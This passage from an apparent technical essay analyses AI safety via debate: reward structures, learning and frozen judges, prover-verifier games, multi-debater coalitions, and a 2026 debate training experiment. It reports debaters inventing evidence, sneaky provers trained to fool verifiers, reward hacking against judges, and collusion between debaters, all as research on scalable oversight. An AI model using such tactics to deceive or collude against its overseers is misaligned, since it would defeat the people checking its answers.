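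The scoring scale runs to 100 and gives extra weight to catching mistakes. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83.5 when collaborating, 82.1 when seeking consensus and 62.1 when competing. GPT-4o mini alone scored 81.0. Across four pairings, collaboration beat competition by 12 to 37 points. Competing models invented evidence and overstated their confidence.

Even without training, a shared interest in agreement can lead a debater to give up a correct judgement. In the consensus-seeking debates, this happened often to the stronger model when it was much stronger than the other, and the pair scored close to the average of the two models working alone. Chen and colleagues prove that if the debaters discard disagreements that would have changed the judge's decision, the judge makes more mistakes.

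Their argument against competition is that it always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer. This follows from their assumption that a debater can send the same messages, with the same effect on the judge, whether its side is true or false. The truth then has no advantage, so the honest margin is zero, and opposed rewards can't make the debaters honest. The result doesn't apply to debates where the truth is easier to support.

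For the collaborative debates, Chen and colleagues assume that each debater's payoff is the amount of information its message gives about the true answer. A developer would have to know that answer to calculate the payoff, which brings back the difficulty that Irving and colleagues had with defining honesty. The experiments didn't use this payoff, because the models were prompted rather than trained on the outcome. The collaborative prompts also asked the models to look for weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence, so the shared goal was only one of several changes. The results are good evidence about how to prompt models that are already fairly cooperative, but weaker evidence about training, where a reward for winning overrode Bob's instructions to be fair.

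### Paying the logarithm of the judge's probability

A shared interest can also arise from a formula that looks competitive. Suppose the judge states a probability *q* that Alice's side is right, and the developer pays Alice ln *q* and Bob ln(1 − *q*). Each debater still wants the judge on its own side, but the total isn't constant:

| Judge's final view | Alice | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
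| 50% for Alice | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% for Alice | −0.11 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| 10% for Alice | −2.30 | −0.11 | −1.20 |

If a piece of evidence is equally likely to move the judge to 90% or to 10%, each debater expects a score of −1.20 from raising it and −0.69 from leaving it out, so both prefer to keep the judge undecided.

The effect also occurs when the odds aren't exactly even. Each debater gains from raising the evidence only if they think it has at least a 73% chance of moving the judge their way. If Alice and Bob agree that the chance of its favoring Alice is between 27% and 73%, neither brings it up, even though it would have settled the question. This happens because the logarithm makes a large loss count for more than an equally large gain. If the payoffs were squared probabilities instead, each debater would get 0.25 from an undecided judge and an average of 0.41 from raising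 the evidence at even odds, so both would want to raise it.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared three such rewards in training: the judge's probability *q*, its logarithm, and its log-odds ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The log-odds reward is zero-sum because Bob's log-odds are the negative of Alice's. After one round of training, debaters trained on the logarithm won 41% of their debates against debaters trained on the probability, and those trained on the log-odds won 42% against the same opponents.

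The plain probability was therefore slightly better, but the zero-sum log-odds did about as badly as the logarithm, so the difference probably had little to do with shared interests. The comparison also measured only who won. Debaters that avoided decisive evidence might win just as often, but the judge would stay close to 50%.

### Graded scores

Developers can give partial credit without creating a shared interest by using the graded scores of Irving and colleagues, in which Alice gets *a* and Bob gets −*a*. If *a* = 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the judge's probability that Alice is right, both debaters get 0 when the judge is undecided. They also get 0 on average if one of them raises evidence that is equally likely to move the judge to 90% or 10%. If Alice thinks the evidence has a 60% chance of helping her, she expects 0.16 from raising it. When the debaters agree about the chances, one of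 them has a reason to raise the evidence unless the chances are exactly even.

The same scale can handle the cases where joint rewards seem appealing. If both answers are equally good, both debaters get 0. If Alice's answer is mostly right and Bob's has a serious error, she might get 0.4 and he −0.4. An inconclusive debate can also count as 0 for both, so the risk of confusing the judge no longer deters a debater from pointing out a flaw when doing so would improve its chances.

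Irving and colleagues also mention an adjustment borrowed from Go, where the second player receives extra points to make up for moving second. If Alice gains 0.1 on average from speaking first, the developer can move 0.1 from her score to Bob's in every debate, and the scores still add up to zero. Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask people for such fine-grained scores, but noted that sufficiently noisy yes-or-no verdicts can serve the same purpose. Averaging several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, is a practical version of this.

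Scores that must sum to zero can't measure how good a debate was overall. Two answers of equal quality each earn 0, whether both are excellent or both are poor, so a debater has a reason to fix a weakness only if its opponent can exploit it.

Partial credit can also reward a debater for arguments that usually lose. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, Bob learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints rarely won him a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won him one or two, and each vote was worth an eighth of the reward.

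## What happens when the judge is trained together with the debaters?

A judge that learns during training is a third player with its own objective. The resulting game can have an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the debate. Developers can't detect this from the debaters' scores, because the debaters' rewards still add up to zero and each still wins half the time. But developers have a good reason to update the judge, since debaters can learn to exploit one that never changes.

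### A fixed judge is part of the rules

Kovařík and Carey treat the judge, *J*, as a parameter of the game that determines which answers and arguments are allowed, when the debate ends, which fact the judge checks and what payoff each debater receives. Their model also covers a judge who interrupts with questions, as long as the judge's way of asking never changes. Such a judge acts with fixed probabilities and has no goals.

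For each fixed judge *J*, the debate is a zero-sum game with a unique value *v*(*J*). The minimax theorem applies to each of these games, but it does not determine which judge training will produce. Lechner and colleagues criticise earlier theory for mostly analysing the game with a known judge and ignoring that debate is a way of training models.

A judge that learns needs its own reward. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) models debate as a three-player game. Each debater's reward is the probability that the judge picks its answer, and the judge's reward is the probability that it picks a true answer. The debaters' rewards sum to one, but the total for all three players rises with the judge's accuracy, so the three-player game is general-sum.

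### Two equilibria with the same scores

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and a coin flip decides which debater defends the true one. That debater has a document that proves its case. The other has no such document and can't forge one. Both can also make speeches, which the judge can't check. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

In one equilibrium, the debater on the true side shows the document and the judge rules for whoever shows one. In another, the judge ignores the debate and tosses a coin, and the debater on the true side doesn't show the document. Neither debater can gain by changing strategy, because the coin decides the result. The judge can't gain by paying attention, because each debater says the same thing whether it is right or wrong.

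| | Judge's accuracy | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge follows the document | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Judge tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Alice defends the true answer half the time. With the first judge, she wins all of those debates and loses the rest. With the second, she wins half of each. She wins half her debates overall with either judge, so the value *v*(*J*) is 0 for both. To tell the judges apart, a developer needs questions with known answers, on which the true side wins every debate with the first judge and half with the second.

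If the judge would still rule for a debater who unexpectedly showed the document, the debater on the true side would show it, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. But training may never teach the judge to rule this way, because the judge isn't penalized for ignoring evidence while neither debater presents any.

Suppose the debater on the true side shows the document with probability *s*, and the judge acts on a document with probability *f*. The judge is then right with probability 1/2 + *sf*/2, which is also the true side's chance of winning. Each player therefore gains by raising its own probability whenever the other's is positive. If both are 1%, however, a player who raised its own to 100% would gain only about half a percentage point, which is no larger than the typical random error in a win rate over 10,000 debates.

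A small penalty for long arguments can make the bad equilibrium stable. If the penalty for showing the document is equivalent to a one-percentage-point drop in the debater's chance of winning, the debater stays silent unless the judge acts on documents more than 2% of the time.

### Cheap talk and checkable evidence

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them is free and nobody can check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. At equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in. Economists call an equilibrium *babbling* if the messages carry no information. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the sender's and receiver's interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives them the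 same payoffs as babbling.

One of the two debaters always wants the judge to be right, but the judge can benefit from this only if it can identify that debater. To do so, it needs something the other debater can't imitate, such as a document it can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. An unexpected document is proof, but an unexpected speech could have come from either debater, so responding to surprises helps the judge only when they include checkable evidence.

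### Letting the judge commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler game with one debater, called the prover. The prover is always rewarded for getting a weaker model, the verifier, to answer "yes", while the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. In a good outcome, some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one. Whether equilibria have these two properties depends on which player commits to a strategy first. In each case below, the players see the question only after both have committed.

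| Order of commitment | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Verifier first | All are good |
| Both at once | Some are good, but in others the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover first | The prover does best by revealing nothing |

The result for a prover that goes first comes from its reward, the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". As with the logarithmic reward for debaters discussed earlier, the prover scores better on average by leaving the verifier undecided than by helping it tell true claims from false ones.

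In the document example, a judge that committed first would choose to follow documents, because it could foresee that the true side would respond by showing one. The coin-tossing equilibrium would then disappear. To commit first in this sense, the developer has to keep *J* fixed and also choose it by how accurate it will be once the debaters have adapted to it.

Anil and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can find the good equilibrium in a very small game. The prover sees a 0 or a 1 and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send "1" only when it sees a 1 and "0" only when it sees a 0, but it can send any of several neutral messages in either case. If the prover starts by sending every permitted message at least occasionally, gradient descent on both players leads to the good protocol, in which the verifier answers 1 only when it receives "1". This agrees with the document example,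 where *s* and *f* each increase the other whenever both are positive.

Hammond and Adam-Day found a limit to the verifier-first result, which assumes that a verifier that makes no mistakes is possible. If the verifier has to make some mistakes and training rewards its average accuracy, it may accept false claims on rare questions to do better on a common one. They give an example with an equilibrium that isn't a valid proof system and a valid proof system that isn't an equilibrium. "Valid" here means only that the verifier accepts every true claim with a higher probability than any false one.

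They fix the result by grading the verifier on its worst question of each type, true and false. In a game with one prover, the valid proof systems are then exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first. Measuring the worst case is much harder than measuring an average, and they didn't train for it directly in their experiments.

### Frozen judges and exploitation

A frozen judge keeps the debaters in a single zero-sum game, so all the results about values and interchangeability apply. It also gives the debaters unlimited attempts to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues, who froze their judge, treated a decline in its accuracy during training as a sign of reward hacking.

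Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of exploitation on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In one experiment, they rewarded a prover only for its score from a fixed verifier and trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then trained a new verifier on labelled solutions that included the misleading ones, and repeated the process. The prover generally needed more training to exploit each new verifier.

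*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a general argument for updating the judge. As a model improves, it produces text unlike anything its evaluator saw in training, so the evaluator's scores become less reliable. Updating the evaluator on the model's recent output can correct this.

### Refitting the judge between rounds

If developers refit the judge at intervals, the debaters play a sequence of zero-sum games, each with its own value and equilibria. If a refit changes the expected payoff of every transcript by at most δ, the value of the game also changes by at most δ. If neither debater could gain more than ε by changing strategy before the refit, neither can gain more than ε + 2δ after it, because the payoff of its current strategy may have fallen by δ and the payoff of the alternative may have risen by δ. For example, if ε and δ are both 0.05, neither debater can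 gain more than 0.15 by changing strategy after the refit.

A refit that removes an exploit usually changes some payoffs much more than that. If a trick used to win every time and now loses every time, δ is 2, and the debaters have to learn a new equilibrium. Refitting the judge after every small improvement would leave them little time to learn it.

In their main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained a single prover to play both a "helpful" and a "sneaky" role. The helpful prover received more reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did. Each round began by training a new verifier from the same starting weights on a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds. Including the old solutions should help each new verifier recognize tricks from those rounds.

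The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training separate sneaky provers against them for up to 8,000 steps. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of these attacks succeeded after the initial round. With a thousandth, some attacks kept working until round 4. Training was unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. This may be because the sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, which would be a reason not to use a copy of the debaters as the judge.

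People with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. A pilot study found no significant improvement in human accuracy when the prover was rewarded only for being convincing. Debaters rewarded only for winning have an incentive closer to that prover's, although they also face an opponent who can point out errors.

A judge can become more accurate in training without learning to check arguments. Under another reward, which gave provers nothing extra for convincing solutions that didn't fit their role, the verifiers didn't steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier recognise the role instead of finding the error. A debate judge could similarly learn how the debater on the wrong side usually sounds.

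Anil and colleagues propose testing for this problem by freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover against it. In one of their tasks, the verifier could see only part of an image, and the prover told it where to look for a blue plus sign. In this test, a verifier trained against a self-interested prover accepted no false claims, while one trained with a cooperative prover accepted all of them.

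### Training everyone at once

When all the players learn continuously, their relative speeds partly determine which equilibrium they approach. Hammond and Adam-Day recommend that the provers learn much faster than the verifier. The provers then nearly finish adapting to each small change in the verifier, as if the verifier had committed to its strategy first. Under suitable conditions, a version of this method converges to an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first, if it starts close enough to one.

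Anil and colleagues did the opposite in their small message game, updating the verifier five times for each prover update. This is closer to the prover-first order, which they argue against on theoretical grounds, but the verifier still learned the right protocol within a few hundred updates. The order may matter less in such a simple game. In prover-estimator debate, where Bob already has to learn faster than Alice, a judge trained alongside them would probably have to learn more slowly than both.

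Hammond and Adam-Day tested debate with a judge that learned alongside both debaters. In one task, the judge had to decide whether two small graphs were the same apart from the labels on their nodes. The judge can do this with a simple method, picking a node in one graph and asking for its match in the other. A judge with a single prover learned to do this almost perfectly, but in debate, joint training didn't find the method and the judge didn't improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference to the task, since the method is harder to learn with several provers.

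The other task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the debaters and the smaller GPT-4o mini played the judge, and both went through eight rounds of fine-tuning. Debate was modestly more accurate than a judge trained alone, but the judge accepted too few programs. It had started out rejecting most of them, and the fine-tuning data included only the cases it had judged correctly. Those were mostly rejections, so each round taught it to reject more.

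Replacing some of the judge's verdicts with the true answers during training greatly reduced this problem. It also reduced the share of programs that the judge got wrong in all ten attempts, especially for debate. The correction required known answers, which a developer won't have for the questions that most need a debate.

### More recent co-trained judges

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 train a problem-solving model together with another that checks its work. They aren't debates, but they show what a learning judge needs. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training the solver and the verifier, and uses known answers to reward the verifier's final judgement. *STRIDE* (2026) describes a weakness of an earlier design in which the solver also learned from the verifier's scores for individual steps. Those scores were hard to align with the correctness of the final answer, which made the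 solver's updates unreliable.

*V₁* (2026) trains one network both to write programs and to score them, and identifies two ways this can fail. The network may learn to give every program a score of about 0.5, which is never far wrong but carries no information. *V₁* addresses this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth, which is either 0 or 1, so a score of 0.5 earns no reward. The network may also start writing empty programs if its scoring practice includes pairs of wrong solutions, because an empty program is easy to mark as wrong. Sharing weights between the judge and the debaters could create a similar incentive to make debates easy to judge instead of informative.

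In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), a judge scores questions and answers without access to the correct answers. Its training includes a reward of 1 for giving exactly one score in the required format. A judge that gave every answer the same score would receive this reward in full, so the reward keeps the training code running but doesn't push the judge away from an uninformative equilibrium.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses Kirchner and colleagues' finding that their helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. It splits the prover into a solver, trained for correctness, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The equilibria of this game correspond exactly to translators that are faithful to the solution and produce checkable work. Training was stable, and the loss of accuracy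 disappeared.

### Where the judge's labels come from

People can label only some questions reliably, so a judge retrained on their labels has to generalise to the rest. Kirchner and colleagues relied on known answers throughout and left open whether their method works where such answers are scarce. Lechner and colleagues prove that a few errors by the judge can cause a large error in what a model learns from debate.

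Refitting the judge can't correct a mistake that its training labels share. If people consistently accept a certain kind of false argument, the judge will learn to accept it and the debaters will learn to use it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a model and its evaluator can settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking in this way. The debaters' win rates would look normal, so to find the problem, a developer would have to test the judge on questions whose answers come from a more reliable source than the people who label its training data.

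## What happens with three or more debaters?

With three or more debaters, the equilibria can have different values and may not be interchangeable, even if the total reward never changes.

In the earlier debate, Alice and Bob each got a bonus of 0.6 for giving matching answers. Suppose a third player, Carol, never speaks and gets a reward equal to minus the sum of theirs. The three rewards always add up to zero, but Carol makes no choices, so Alice and Bob have the same three equilibria as before. In two of them, Alice and Bob each get 0.6 and Carol gets −1.2. In the third, they each get about 0.51 and Carol gets about −1.02. Adding a silent player like Carol turns any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games can have all the problems of two-player general-sum games.

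The two-player proof fails here because a change that hurts Alice might help only Carol, and then Bob has no reason to make it.

### Rewarding the majority

Suppose three debaters each give a true or a false answer, and those who gave the majority answer split a prize of 1 equally.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give the true answer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All give the false answer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
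| Only Alice gives the false answer | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two rows are equilibria, because a debater who switches alone gets nothing. The third row combines Alice's strategy from the false equilibrium with Bob's and Carol's from the true one. It isn't an equilibrium, since Alice could get 1/3 by switching to her strategy from the true equilibrium. The payoffs sum to 1 in every row.

If Bob and Carol each tell the truth with probability *q*, independently of each other, Alice gains (2*q* − 1)/3 by telling the truth instead of lying. Training therefore favours the truth only on questions where the debaters already tell the truth more than half the time, and it makes them lie more consistently on questions where they tell the truth less than half the time.

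A judge could break the false equilibrium by sometimes siding with a dissenter. Suppose that when one debater disagrees with the rest, the judge either gives that debater the whole prize or splits it among the others. If three debaters are all lying, one gains by telling the truth when the judge would side with it more than one time in three. With *n* debaters, the threshold is one in *n*.

But a lone liar also needs a lower win rate for lying to be worthwhile. The liar in OpenAI's MNIST experiment won about 11% of its games. At that rate, a debater would win less often by lying than by being honest against one honest opponent, but more often against nine, unless the extra opponents made the lie harder to defend.

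### Coalitions

Alice gets 1/3 when everyone agrees, but she can guarantee herself an average of only 1/6. Her safest strategy is to toss a coin to choose between the two answers. If Bob and Carol give the same answer, she matches it half the time, getting 1/3 when she does and nothing when she doesn't. If she favours one answer, they can both give the other, and she averages less than 1/6.

In a two-player constant-sum game, the amounts the players can guarantee themselves add up to the whole prize. Here the three guarantees add up to only 1/2, and who gets the rest depends on which players manage to coordinate.

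Bob and Carol can hold Alice to an average of 1/6, and get 5/12 each, by looking at the same coin and both giving the true answer on heads and the false one on tails. If they toss separate coins, they disagree half the time, which puts Alice in the majority whatever she says, and she averages 1/3. No way of randomising separately holds her below 1/3. A shared coin made no difference to equilibrium payoffs in two-player zero-sum debates, but here it can halve what Alice gets. Bob and Carol might coordinate by accident if they were copies of one model using the same random seed.

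Such a coalition may not last, because Alice could offer Carol more than 5/12 to change sides. A division of the prize that no pair could improve on would have to give every pair at least 5/6. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 5/2, which counts each debater twice, so the prize would have to be at least 5/4. The seven-player Diplomacy agents described earlier also competed for a fixed total, and their scores depended heavily on whether the other players shared their habits.

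### Treating a team as one player

A developer could give Bob and Carol a common reward and treat them as a single player. If they can choose their answers jointly, the game is a two-player constant-sum game and Alice's value is 1/6.

If the two teammates have to randomise separately, they can only hold their opponent to 1/3, while she can only guarantee herself 1/6, so the game has no value. The team has the same problem as the earlier debater who forgot her first choice, and showing both teammates the same secret random number solves it.

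### A new pair at each step

Irving and colleagues suggest using a different pair of debaters for each step of a debate. At step 7, for example, Alice₇ and Bob₇ each make a statement. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner in every pair, so each pair's rewards add up to zero. The advantage is that Alice₇ has no reason to defend a lie that Alice₂ told.

With the other pairs' strategies fixed, each pair plays an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, but the pairs can affect each other. Suppose there are two pairs and the judge values consistency. When the members of one pair disagree, the judge picks the one that agrees with the other pair, and otherwise calls a draw. Everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is everyone telling the same lie. If one debater in the truthful equilibrium switches to the lie, that debater loses and would want to switch back.

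Irving and colleagues also note that a judge may find it much harder to assess a statement in the middle of a debate than to pick an overall winner, just as an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. They add that equilibria are harder to compute with more than two players.

They note that giving every Alice the same score recovers two-player debate. This also brings back Alice₇'s reason to defend Alice₂'s lie, and it makes the Alices a team. The Alices can coordinate through the transcript, but a later Alice won't know about a private choice, such as where an earlier one hid a flaw, unless the developer gives her access to it.

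### Pairwise contests

In another design, the judge compares the debaters two at a time, and each debater's payoff is the sum of its scores. This is a *polymatrix game*, in which each player chooses one strategy and uses it against all its opponents. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) examines which properties of two-player zero-sum games still hold when all the players' payoffs add up to zero.

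| Property of two-player zero-sum games | Does it hold for pairwise contests? |
|---|---|
| Linear programming finds an equilibrium | Yes |
| Each player's frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium | Yes |
| Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium | No |
| Equilibrium strategies guarantee the best worst-case payoff | No |
| Equilibria are interchangeable | No |

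The linear program finds strategies that minimize the sum of the players' best-response payoffs. That sum can't be below zero, because the players' actual payoffs add up to zero and a best response never earns less than the current strategy. It equals zero exactly when no player can gain by changing strategy, that is, at an equilibrium. A player's score depends on each opponent separately, so correlation between the opponents' choices doesn't affect the player's expected score. If all the players learn with low regret, their average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium, as in two-player debates.

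Payoffs can differ between equilibria, as in this three-player game. Alice always shows heads, while Bob and Carol choose heads or tails. Bob wins 1 from Alice if their choices differ and loses 1 to her if they match. He wins 1 from Carol if their choices match and loses 1 to her if they differ. In one equilibrium, Bob shows tails and Carol shows heads, so Alice gets −1, Bob gets 0 and Carol gets 1. In another, Carol still shows heads but Bob tosses a coin to choose, and everyone's average payoff is 0.

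Carol could guarantee herself 0 by tossing a coin, but she doesn't do so in any equilibrium. If she did, Bob would always show tails to beat Alice, and Carol would then do better by always showing heads.

To show that interchangeability fails, Cai and colleagues use a game in which three players each choose heads or tails, and each pair compares choices. If the two choices match, Alice beats Bob, Bob beats Carol and Carol beats Alice. If they differ, the result is reversed. All heads and all tails are both equilibria, and everyone gets 0 in each. But combining choices from the two may not give an equilibrium. If Alice chooses tails while the others choose heads, Carol loses to both and gets −2, and she could get 2 by switching to tails.

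These problems arise because each debater has to use one strategy against several opponents. If debaters could choose a separate strategy for each opponent, the game would split into ordinary two-player debates, and the usual results would apply to each. A developer could arrange this by running the debates separately, but a debater's choices would still be linked if it had to defend the same answer in all of them.

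### Honesty in pairwise contests

Interchangeability fails when *n* debaters compete in pairs, but the honest-margin result still holds if every contest uses the same symmetric zero-sum rules and an honest strategy *h* has margin *g* in each one.

1. At equilibrium, no debater can gain by switching to *h*. Against each opponent, *h* earns at least *g* times the probability that the opponent lies. Each debater's reward is therefore at least *g* times the sum of its opponents' probabilities of lying.
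2. Add this up over all the debaters. Their rewards sum to 0, and each debater's probability of lying appears *n* − 1 times. If *L* is the sum of these probabilities, then *g*(*n* − 1)*L* can't be more than 0, so nobody lies.

If each debater could still gain up to ε in total score by changing strategy, the same steps give

*L* ≤ *n*ε/((*n* − 1)*g*).

For *g* = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.2 with two debaters and 0.15 with three. The proof works only if the judge scores each pair separately, so it doesn't apply to the majority game, where a debater's reward depends on all three answers together.

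### Competing persuaders

One reason to add debaters is that a new one might reveal something the others prefer to hide. Economists have studied this with models in which several *senders* choose what evidence to produce for a *receiver*, who then makes a decision.

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), the senders don't know what their investigations will find, but they can choose any investigation at no cost and can't fake the result. An extra sender can add information but can't take any away. With two or more senders, an outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no sender would gain by revealing more. Each additional sender can rule out some equilibria, but full revelation is always an equilibrium.

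Their main example is a trial in which 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor acting alone would design an investigation that clears some of the innocent and leaves everyone else exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so that the judge convicts 60% of defendants. A defence lawyer acting alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both take part, the only equilibrium reveals the truth in every case. If the judge were convicting 60%, for instance, the defence would gain by investigating further and clearing the remaining innocent defendants.

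Exactly opposed interests don't guarantee that the two lawyers will reveal everything. If each side's payoff is linear in the judge's probability, new evidence doesn't change either side's expected payoff, so saying nothing is also an equilibrium. Ravindran and Cui (2020) similarly prove in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that, when senders investigate independently, every equilibrium is fully revealing if and only if the payoffs are nonlinear between every pair of states.

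The graded score discussed earlier is linear in the judge's probability, so debaters who don't know which way a piece of evidence will point have no reason to ask for it. Debaters often do know which way it will point, but unlike these senders, they can also make misleading arguments.

Competition can even reduce the information people get. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works, but not the other's. Each gets a market share of 0.34 if both reveal and 0.25 if neither does, but a company that reveals alone gets 0.20 while its rival gets 0.40, so both stay silent. If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

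In general, competition reliably helps when each sender can supply any missing information on its own. Debaters meet this condition only if they can find and demonstrate the flaws in each other's arguments, which obfuscated arguments can prevent.

People may also reveal less than they would in equilibrium. In an experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two senders acting in turn revealed more than one sender did, and the receiver earned more, but the senders still didn't reveal everything.

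### Competing advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues for having many AI advisers, even if none of them shares the user's goals. Each adviser's reward depends on what the user eventually does, not on winning. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals is close to the user's.

Suppose a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model scores a prescription by how well it helps the patient recover, plus 0.3 if the drug is its sponsor's. If there are three drugs, each made by a different company with its own model, the bonuses add 0.1 to every drug's average score. This doesn't favour any drug, so the drug with the highest average score is also the best by the doctor's standards.

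In one version of the model, each adviser commits to a way of answering questions, and the user then picks the adviser that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that if the weighted average of the advisers' goals is within ε of the user's goals, apart from a constant, she does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

The proof is by contradiction. If the user did more than 2ε worse than she would with perfect advice, any adviser could attract her by answering as a perfectly aligned adviser would. At equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one perfect advice would produce. The weighted average of their goals must then rate the current outcome at least as highly too. But that average is within ε of the user's own goals, so the current outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her, which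 contradicts the assumption.

If the third company stays out of the market, the average extra value is 0.15 for two of the drugs and 0 for the third. The constant closest to all three values is 0.075, which leaves an ε of 0.075, so the doctor could lose up to 0.15. Two advisers who each prefer their own drug might fail to mention that the third is better.

Collina and colleagues tested the assumption by generating 100 variants of a prompt for rating films and comparing the resulting ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 71% lower than the best single variant. A simple average did worse than the best single variant, so the weights matter. The user doesn't need to know them for the theorem to hold. In small simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second adviser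 usually helped her considerably.

This guarantee depends on the mix of advisers' goals, on the advisers committing to their behaviour in advance, and on the user knowing how each would behave and responding as well as possible. It doesn't come from zero-sum rewards. A user who can't check the advice may choose whichever adviser appeals to her most. El (2025) warns in *Moloch's Bargain* that optimising language models to compete for audiences can make them less aligned.

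## How close to zero-sum are the debates that have been trained?

Most trained debates have been close to zero-sum. Developers divide a fixed reward between the two debaters according to the judge's verdict, then add small penalties for things like excessive length. The failures happened mostly because the debaters could fool the judge, which is possible even when their rewards are exactly opposed.

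### The reward rule at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published the most informative experiment so far. Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, share one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge can solve about 67% of the competition-style mathematics problems itself. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the run the judge is weaker than the model it supervises.

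| Part of the reward | Debaters' total | Does it matter at equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets *r*, the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob gets 1 − *r* | Always 1 | This is the constant-sum game itself |
| A critique or rebuttal over the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess | Falls below 1 | Possibly a little |
| A reward of −1 replaces everything else if a debater's private reasoning has the wrong format | Falls to 0 or less | Not if debaters can avoid the mistake |
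| A negative reward replaces everything else if Alice doesn't put her final answer in a box | Falls below 1 | Not if she can avoid the mistake |

The format rules have little effect on how close the game is to zero-sum. Any short, correctly formatted turn earns at least 0, so a debater that can avoid breaking the format will always do so at equilibrium. Models do sometimes break it, especially early in training. If Bob breaks the format 1% of the time and this doesn't affect the judge, his expected reward is 0.99(1 − *r*) − 0.01. The debaters' total is then 0.98 + 0.01*r*, which varies by at most 0.01.

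The length penalty is harder to dismiss because the length of Bob's critique depends on Alice's solution. A subtle error might take 130 words to explain when the limit is 100. The penalty then depends on both debaters' choices, so the game fails the exact test for strategic equivalence. But Bob gains from exceeding the limit only if the extra words increase his reward from the judge by more than the penalty. Kenton and colleagues don't give the penalty per word. If it were 0.01, for example, 30 extra words would reduce Bob's payoff by 0.3, so they would have to win him more than 2.4 extra votes out of eight on average.

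A developer who wanted a constant total could cut critiques off at the limit. They could also treat formatting errors as forfeits, with 0 for the offender and 1 for the opponent, but each debater would then gain by provoking the other's errors, whereas under the actual rule Alice gains nothing when Bob gets −1.

As mentioned earlier, the paper describes no KL penalty, but the training algorithm is proprietary and may include one.

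### What training achieved

With these rewards, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%. A model trained alone against the same judge peaked at 72.6%, and one rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

The size of this gain is uncertain. The figures pool four debate runs and three single-player runs, but include only one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

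The difference after the peak matters more than two extra percentage points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The single player's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the true answers and 0 if they are unrelated. The coefficient declined steadily in single-player training and held up much longer with Bob present.

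The rewards also outweighed the instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, training still brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test, because deception learned during earlier training might be harder to remove.

### A constant-sum game that failed

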